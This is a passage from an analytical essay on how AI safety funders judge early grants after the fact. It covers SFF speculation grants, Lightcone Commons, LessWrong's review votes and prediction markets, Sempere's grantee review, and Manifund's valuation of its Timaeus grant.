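On these figures, the panel endorsed 82% of the speculators' money in 2024 and 91% in 2025. In each year, all the unendorsed money went to seven organisations that received more from speculators than the panel recommended, so the totals seem to leave out any organisation that received a speculation grant and then no recommendation. The true rates are therefore probably lower.

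Small grants also make it easier for speculators and the panel to agree. About half of the speculation grants listed for 2025 were for $40,000 or less. An organisation usually needs a speculation grant before the panel will consider it, and more than 95% of the applications that past panels evaluated had one, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. A $20,000 grant may therefore mean only that a speculator thought the panel should consider the application. Larger grants test a speculator's judgement better, and for some of these the panel recommended much less than speculators had given. In 2024, speculators gave $480,000 to a laboratory at the Australian National University, while the panel recommended $32,000.

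The panel usually knows little more than the speculator did, because it reads the same application only a few months later, when the work has hardly begun. A speculator who wants a larger budget therefore has to predict the panel's taste. This may not be difficult, since five of the nine panel members SFF named in 2025 are also on its public list of speculators. SFF ignores a panel member's own ratings when it settles that person's grants, but the two groups probably still share many opinions.

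The panel is also short of time. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the 2026 panel had a nominal 30 hours to review more than 200 applications, or about nine minutes each. He spent longer than that, sometimes several times longer, and still thought the process was "clearly breaking down".

When the Survival and Flourishing Fund advertised the programme on the EA Forum, someone who had co-written the 2022 warning about harmful projects raised the same concern about it. If ratings can't go below zero, a speculator may gain by backing a dangerous project that has a small chance of being rated very highly by the panel. Suppose speculators make $1 million of grants, including a reckless one of $50,000, and the settlement budget is $3 million. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance the panel will consider the reckless project a hundred times as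 valuable per dollar as everything else. If it does, the other $950,000 will count for as much as $9,500 spent on the reckless project, and the reckless speculator will collect 84% of the settlement budget, or about $2.5 million. Even if the speculator's refill is zero in the other 90% of cases, the grant returns five times its cost on average.

This is less worrying than it was for impact certificates because the delay is short. The panel decides before anyone knows whether the gamble succeeded, so a lucky result can't influence its decision. The speculator gains only if the panel misjudges the danger. Tallinn can also ignore the formula, since SFF describes the arrangement as non-binding.

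### Lightcone Commons pays back the early funder

Oliver Habryka, who sold the Impact Purchase a share of his Harry Potter parties in 2015, helped design SFF's system. In 2026 he launched a platform that opens a similar process to any large donor (Habryka 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). He expected donors to give $15 million to $25 million in the first round, with another round every three months. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* announced in November that the first round's grants had been decided.

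Donors on the platform can give chosen people, called direct grantors, a budget for immediate grants. If a grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to the project goes back into the grantor's budget. Donors decide whether the budget grows beyond that. Habryka encourages them to give more to grantors whose choices turn out well, and to refund part of the money for projects that narrowly missed getting funded in the round.

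The two rules can give quite different results for Alice's $50,000 grant. The table keeps SFF's multiplier at three and leaves out any optional top-up at Lightcone Commons:

| Later view of the grant | Alice's budget at SFF | Alice's budget at Lightcone Commons |
|---|---|---|
| Worth nothing | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Worth 33,000 first dollars, and the round allocates at least $50,000 | $249,000 | $200,000 |
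| As good as the best dollars in the round | $300,000 | $200,000 |

At SFF, Alice could back a project with a one in three chance of a top rating and still expect to keep her budget. Under the Lightcone Commons default, she can expect to keep it only if the next round is certain to pay, so her safest choice is a project that other donors will obviously want.

Lightcone Commons points out that charitable donors like to go last, because they can spend their money elsewhere if others pay first. Refunding the first donor removes the penalty for going first, so the project can start months earlier. But whether grantors find work that others overlook will depend on whether donors reward it. Habryka planned only limited direct grants in the first round, so there is little evidence yet on how grantors respond.

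### Voting again on old posts

Much alignment research first appears on LessWrong, a forum that holds an annual vote on its older posts. The vote's stated aim is to judge work after the initial hype has faded and its flaws have had time to surface. Members spend two weeks nominating posts, a month reviewing them and two weeks voting. The latest vote covered posts from 2024, which were 13 to 25 months old when the results came out in February 2026.

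According to *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, LessWrong members nominated 671 of that year's 4,826 posts, and 196 of those received both a written review and a positive vote total. In all, 363 people voted. The top fifty posts join a permanent "Best of LessWrong" collection. In some earlier years, authors could also win prizes or a place in a printed book, but the main reward is recognition.

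The first vote, on posts from 2018, was noisy. *2018 Review* reports that 59 people voted and that a typical post got votes from 17 of them. A change of 10 to 15 points in a post's score could move it about ten places. Each voter had a budget of 500 points, and stronger votes used up disproportionately more of it. One voter used 465 of them to lower a single post's score by 30, enough to drop it roughly 20 to 30 places. A similar protest would presumably matter less among 363 voters.

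The later votes also matched readers' first reactions only loosely. A reader found a correlation of 0.36 between the votes and *karma*, the score that posts receive from readers on the site. Excluding one post that people had voted down because of its author raised the correlation to 0.43. It might have been higher if the vote had covered every post, since nomination had already removed most of the unpopular ones. But some of the correlation may arise because high-karma posts attract more readers and people tend to vote for posts they have read.

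Posts about AI made up 20 of the 75 candidates in that first vote but took the first two places and six of the top fifteen, counting a tie. The two winners explain alignment problems to a fairly wide audience, one of them through a story about rockets. The ranking of more technical work depended on who was voting. A post on whether the simplest circuit for a task could contain a harmful subprogram missed the top ten in the full vote, but made it when the organisers counted only members of the AI Alignment Forum, a related site for researchers. In a later discussion of the votes, one member said much of the AI material was too technical for them to judge.

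### Would this post make the top fifty?

LessWrong also uses prediction markets to forecast these votes. When a post reaches 100 karma, an automated account opens a market on Manifold, where people bet play money on whether the post will make the top fifty. Every market opens at 14%. One trader counted 364 posts from 2024 with at least 100 karma, and 50 ÷ 364 is 13.7%. This assumes that all fifty winners had at least 100 karma; if ten had less, the right average would be 11%.

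Until somebody trades, a major research result has the same 14% price as an April Fools' joke or a link to an obituary. The trader who did the count also wrote a guide to profiting from these markets, which suggests looking for prices still at exactly 14%. Many of these prices are easy to correct, but hardly anyone has a reason to do it. When players could still exchange play money for dollars, the trader estimated that being completely right about a post was worth about ten cents. That might be enough for someone to glance at the title but not to check the argument, and it is less than the 29 cents a trader might expect from an obscure paper under Hanson's scheme.

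Trading in these markets can be thin. Manifold's *Will "Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024" make the top fifty*, a market on a survey of that year's technical safety research, had one trader and a price of 24%. Manifold's *Markets by Less Wrong* lists 20 busy markets on posts from 2024, with a median of about ten traders. The last price was at least 85% for three of the posts and at most 21% for the other 17. If those prices were accurate, about four of the 20 posts should have reached the top fifty.

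Traders were doubtful about the more technical alignment posts on that list. A post on whether AI models' written reasoning is misleading had a last price of 9%, and one on a new training approach had 11%. *On green*, a philosophical essay by Joe Carlsmith, reached 93%. But in the markets for the previous year's vote, a technical paper on controlling AI systems that may be trying to subvert their overseers had reached 95%.

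The published results show one clear weakness in the opening prices. Carlsmith took first place and had six posts in the top fifty. If each of his posts had only the 14% chance implied by the opening price, he would have needed about 43 eligible posts to expect six in the top fifty, or nearly one in eight of all eligible posts that year. Anyone who knew his reputation could have improved on the automatic price without reading the posts.

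The last prices are weaker evidence of foresight, because traders could wait for nominations and reviews before betting. A better test would check whether prices from soon after publication predicted the top fifty more accurately than a constant forecast of 14%. Neither LessWrong nor Manifold appears to have published such a test. Even if the markets passed it, that would show only that traders can predict the forum's opinion a year or two later.

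### Looking up what happened to old grants

A funder can also later check what its grantees produced. Nuño Sempere did this in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) for a fund that makes many small grants for AI safety. He looked at two rounds, the larger of which had paid $875,150 to 21 grantees, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019). At least two years had passed, so the grantees had had time to publish.

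Sempere searched for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and compared what he found with what the grant had promised. He left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest and rated the other 23:

| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
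| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere describes this as a success rate of 30 to 40%, but his table shows that 11 of the 23 grants (48%), which received 41% of the money, did at least as well as expected. If all six unclear grants had succeeded, the rate would be 74%, so the estimate depends heavily on how those grants are judged. When Sempere followed up on some grantees who had seemed inactive, he found that they had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

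The clearer cases involved guesswork too. The fund had given Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about alignment. His average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, so Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. But he could not tell whether the videos had led anyone to become a researcher or donor, which he considered the real test. Sempere didn't speak Russian, so he relied largely on the organiser's account to assess a $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow.

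Sempere noticed that people with experience of the work they proposed tended to do much better. Grant-makers can use this, but a fund that applied it too strictly would support only people who could afford to start without pay. He also thought that a low success rate might be appropriate for a fund that takes risks. Judging that would require an estimate of how much each of the six or eleven successes was worth.

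He kept most of his individual ratings private and shared them with some members of the fund. A public verdict based on a quick search could unfairly damage someone's reputation, and he thought most of the failures had been reasonable gambles. Keeping the ratings private made the review less useful to other funders, who could not see which grantees had done well or check his judgements.

### Did $143,000 become $7.6 million?

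In 2026 Manifund tried to measure an early grant's success as an investor would. In August 2023, people to whom it had given budgets had granted Timaeus $143,000, the group's first funding. Timaeus raised about $600,000 in total that year. In June 2026 it merged into a new organisation, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund credited Timaeus with 20% of that sum:

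growth = 0.2 × $160 million ÷ $599,700 = 53

At that rate the $143,000 would have become $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on all such grants. The calculation assumes that Timaeus sold the same share of its impact each year. A start-up's early investors would own a shrinking percentage of the company under that assumption, because new investors keep arriving. If the funders of 2024, 2025 and 2026 each took 20%, the funders of 2023 would keep 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of their original share. The table changes one assumption at a time:

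| Assumption | Growth | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's figures | 53-fold | $7.6 million |
| Timaeus deserves 10% of the credit | 27-fold | $3.8 million |
| Timaeus deserves 50% of the credit | 133-fold | $19.1 million |
| Later funders dilute the early share | 27-fold | $3.9 million |

Manifund had some reason for choosing 20%, since about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. But either halving the credit or allowing for dilution would bring the gain below the programme's total cost.

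The bigger problem is that later funding doesn't directly measure the value of earlier research. Coefficient Giving paid for work that a larger Timaeus team planned to do after 2026, not for the research Timaeus did in 2023. The funding is evidence of confidence in the people, and their early research presumably contributed to that confidence. But a funder may also back a team because it manages staff well or can absorb a lot of money.

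The result is very different if one counts grants from SFF, another repeat funder. SFF gave Timaeus $455,000 in late 2023, then recommended $343,000 in 2024 and $276,000 in 2025. By that measure, the investment would have lost 39% of its value. This doesn't necessarily mean SFF thought less of the research. Timaeus also received $3.5 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025, so it may have needed SFF's money less.

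Later funding also depends on how rich the funders are. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that major donors such as Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, whose money Coefficient Giving distributes, have much of their wealth tied to AI. Grants to the whole field can grow when AI companies boom, even if the research hasn't improved, and a good early grant could look like a poor one if their shares crash.

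The calculation also doesn't estimate counterfactual impact. SFF's much larger grant arrived a few months after Manifund's, so Timaeus might have existed without Manifund. Its founder, Jesse Hoogland, says the early money let the team start months sooner. That head start may have been well worth $143,000, but it doesn't justify crediting the first funder with a share of everything the team later achieved. Under Christiano's certificates, a funder in 2023 would have bought credit only for the work its own money paid for.

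Timaeus is also an unusually good case. Manifund acknowledges that it may be the best AI safety grant of 2023 by this measure. *Regranting in 2026* (Manifund, 2026) estimates a tenfold return on grants to Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming. That figure is based on the money Apollo raised from investors when it set up a company, so it partly reflects expected profits. To compare grant-makers fairly, funders would need to follow every grant, including the ones that led nowhere.

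### How long are the delays, and what can the judge see?

The schemes above, together with the optional sales in Christiano's 2017 grants, have delays ranging from about a month to three years:

| Scheme | Who judges | Delay | What is at stake | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's 2017 grants | The funder | A month to a year | Payment for part of the credit | Finished work |
| SFF speculation grants | A panel of about twelve | Months | The speculator's budget | The original application |
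| Lightcone Commons direct grants | Donors and their advisers | About three months | The grantor's budget | The original application |
| LessWrong's annual vote | Forum members | One to two years | Recognition | The post and later discussion |
| Sempere's review | One researcher | Two years or more | Feedback to the fund | Public output |
| Manifund's calculation | Manifund | Three years | Manifund's reputation | Later funding |

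Schemes that distribute more money tend to judge work sooner. SFF and Lightcone Commons distribute tens of millions of dollars in rounds where judges see almost no results, while the reviews that wait longest move no money directly. Early judgement is understandable, because applicants need quick decisions and speculators could not make more grants if they had to wait three years for their budgets to be refilled. But it means that the largest schemes reward the first grant-maker for agreeing with other judges who have little more evidence.

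Of these judges, LessWrong's voters come closest to seeing how research turned out. In two years, developers release several generations of AI models, so a specific prediction about how models will behave may already have proved right or wrong. For conceptual work, voters mostly see whether other people found the idea useful. None of the judges has seen whether a method works on systems far more capable than people.

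The judges also come from a small circle. Habryka helped design SFF's speculation grants, leads the organisation that runs both LessWrong and Lightcone Commons, and led the Long-Term Future Fund's grant-making in the rounds that Sempere reviewed. Mowshowitz has served as a speculator, a panel member at SFF and an adviser at Lightcone Commons. People who know the field well can judge it more quickly, but agreement among them is weak evidence that an outsider would reach the same judgement.

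LessWrong could test how much its verdicts change over time by holding a second vote on the 75 posts from 2018, now eight years old. Some discuss AI systems that were hypothetical then but are familiar now. The organisers could also recruit a separate group of voters from alignment researchers who don't use the forum, and compare both new rankings with the original. If the forum's ranking had barely changed but the outsiders disagreed with it, finding different judges would help more than waiting longer.
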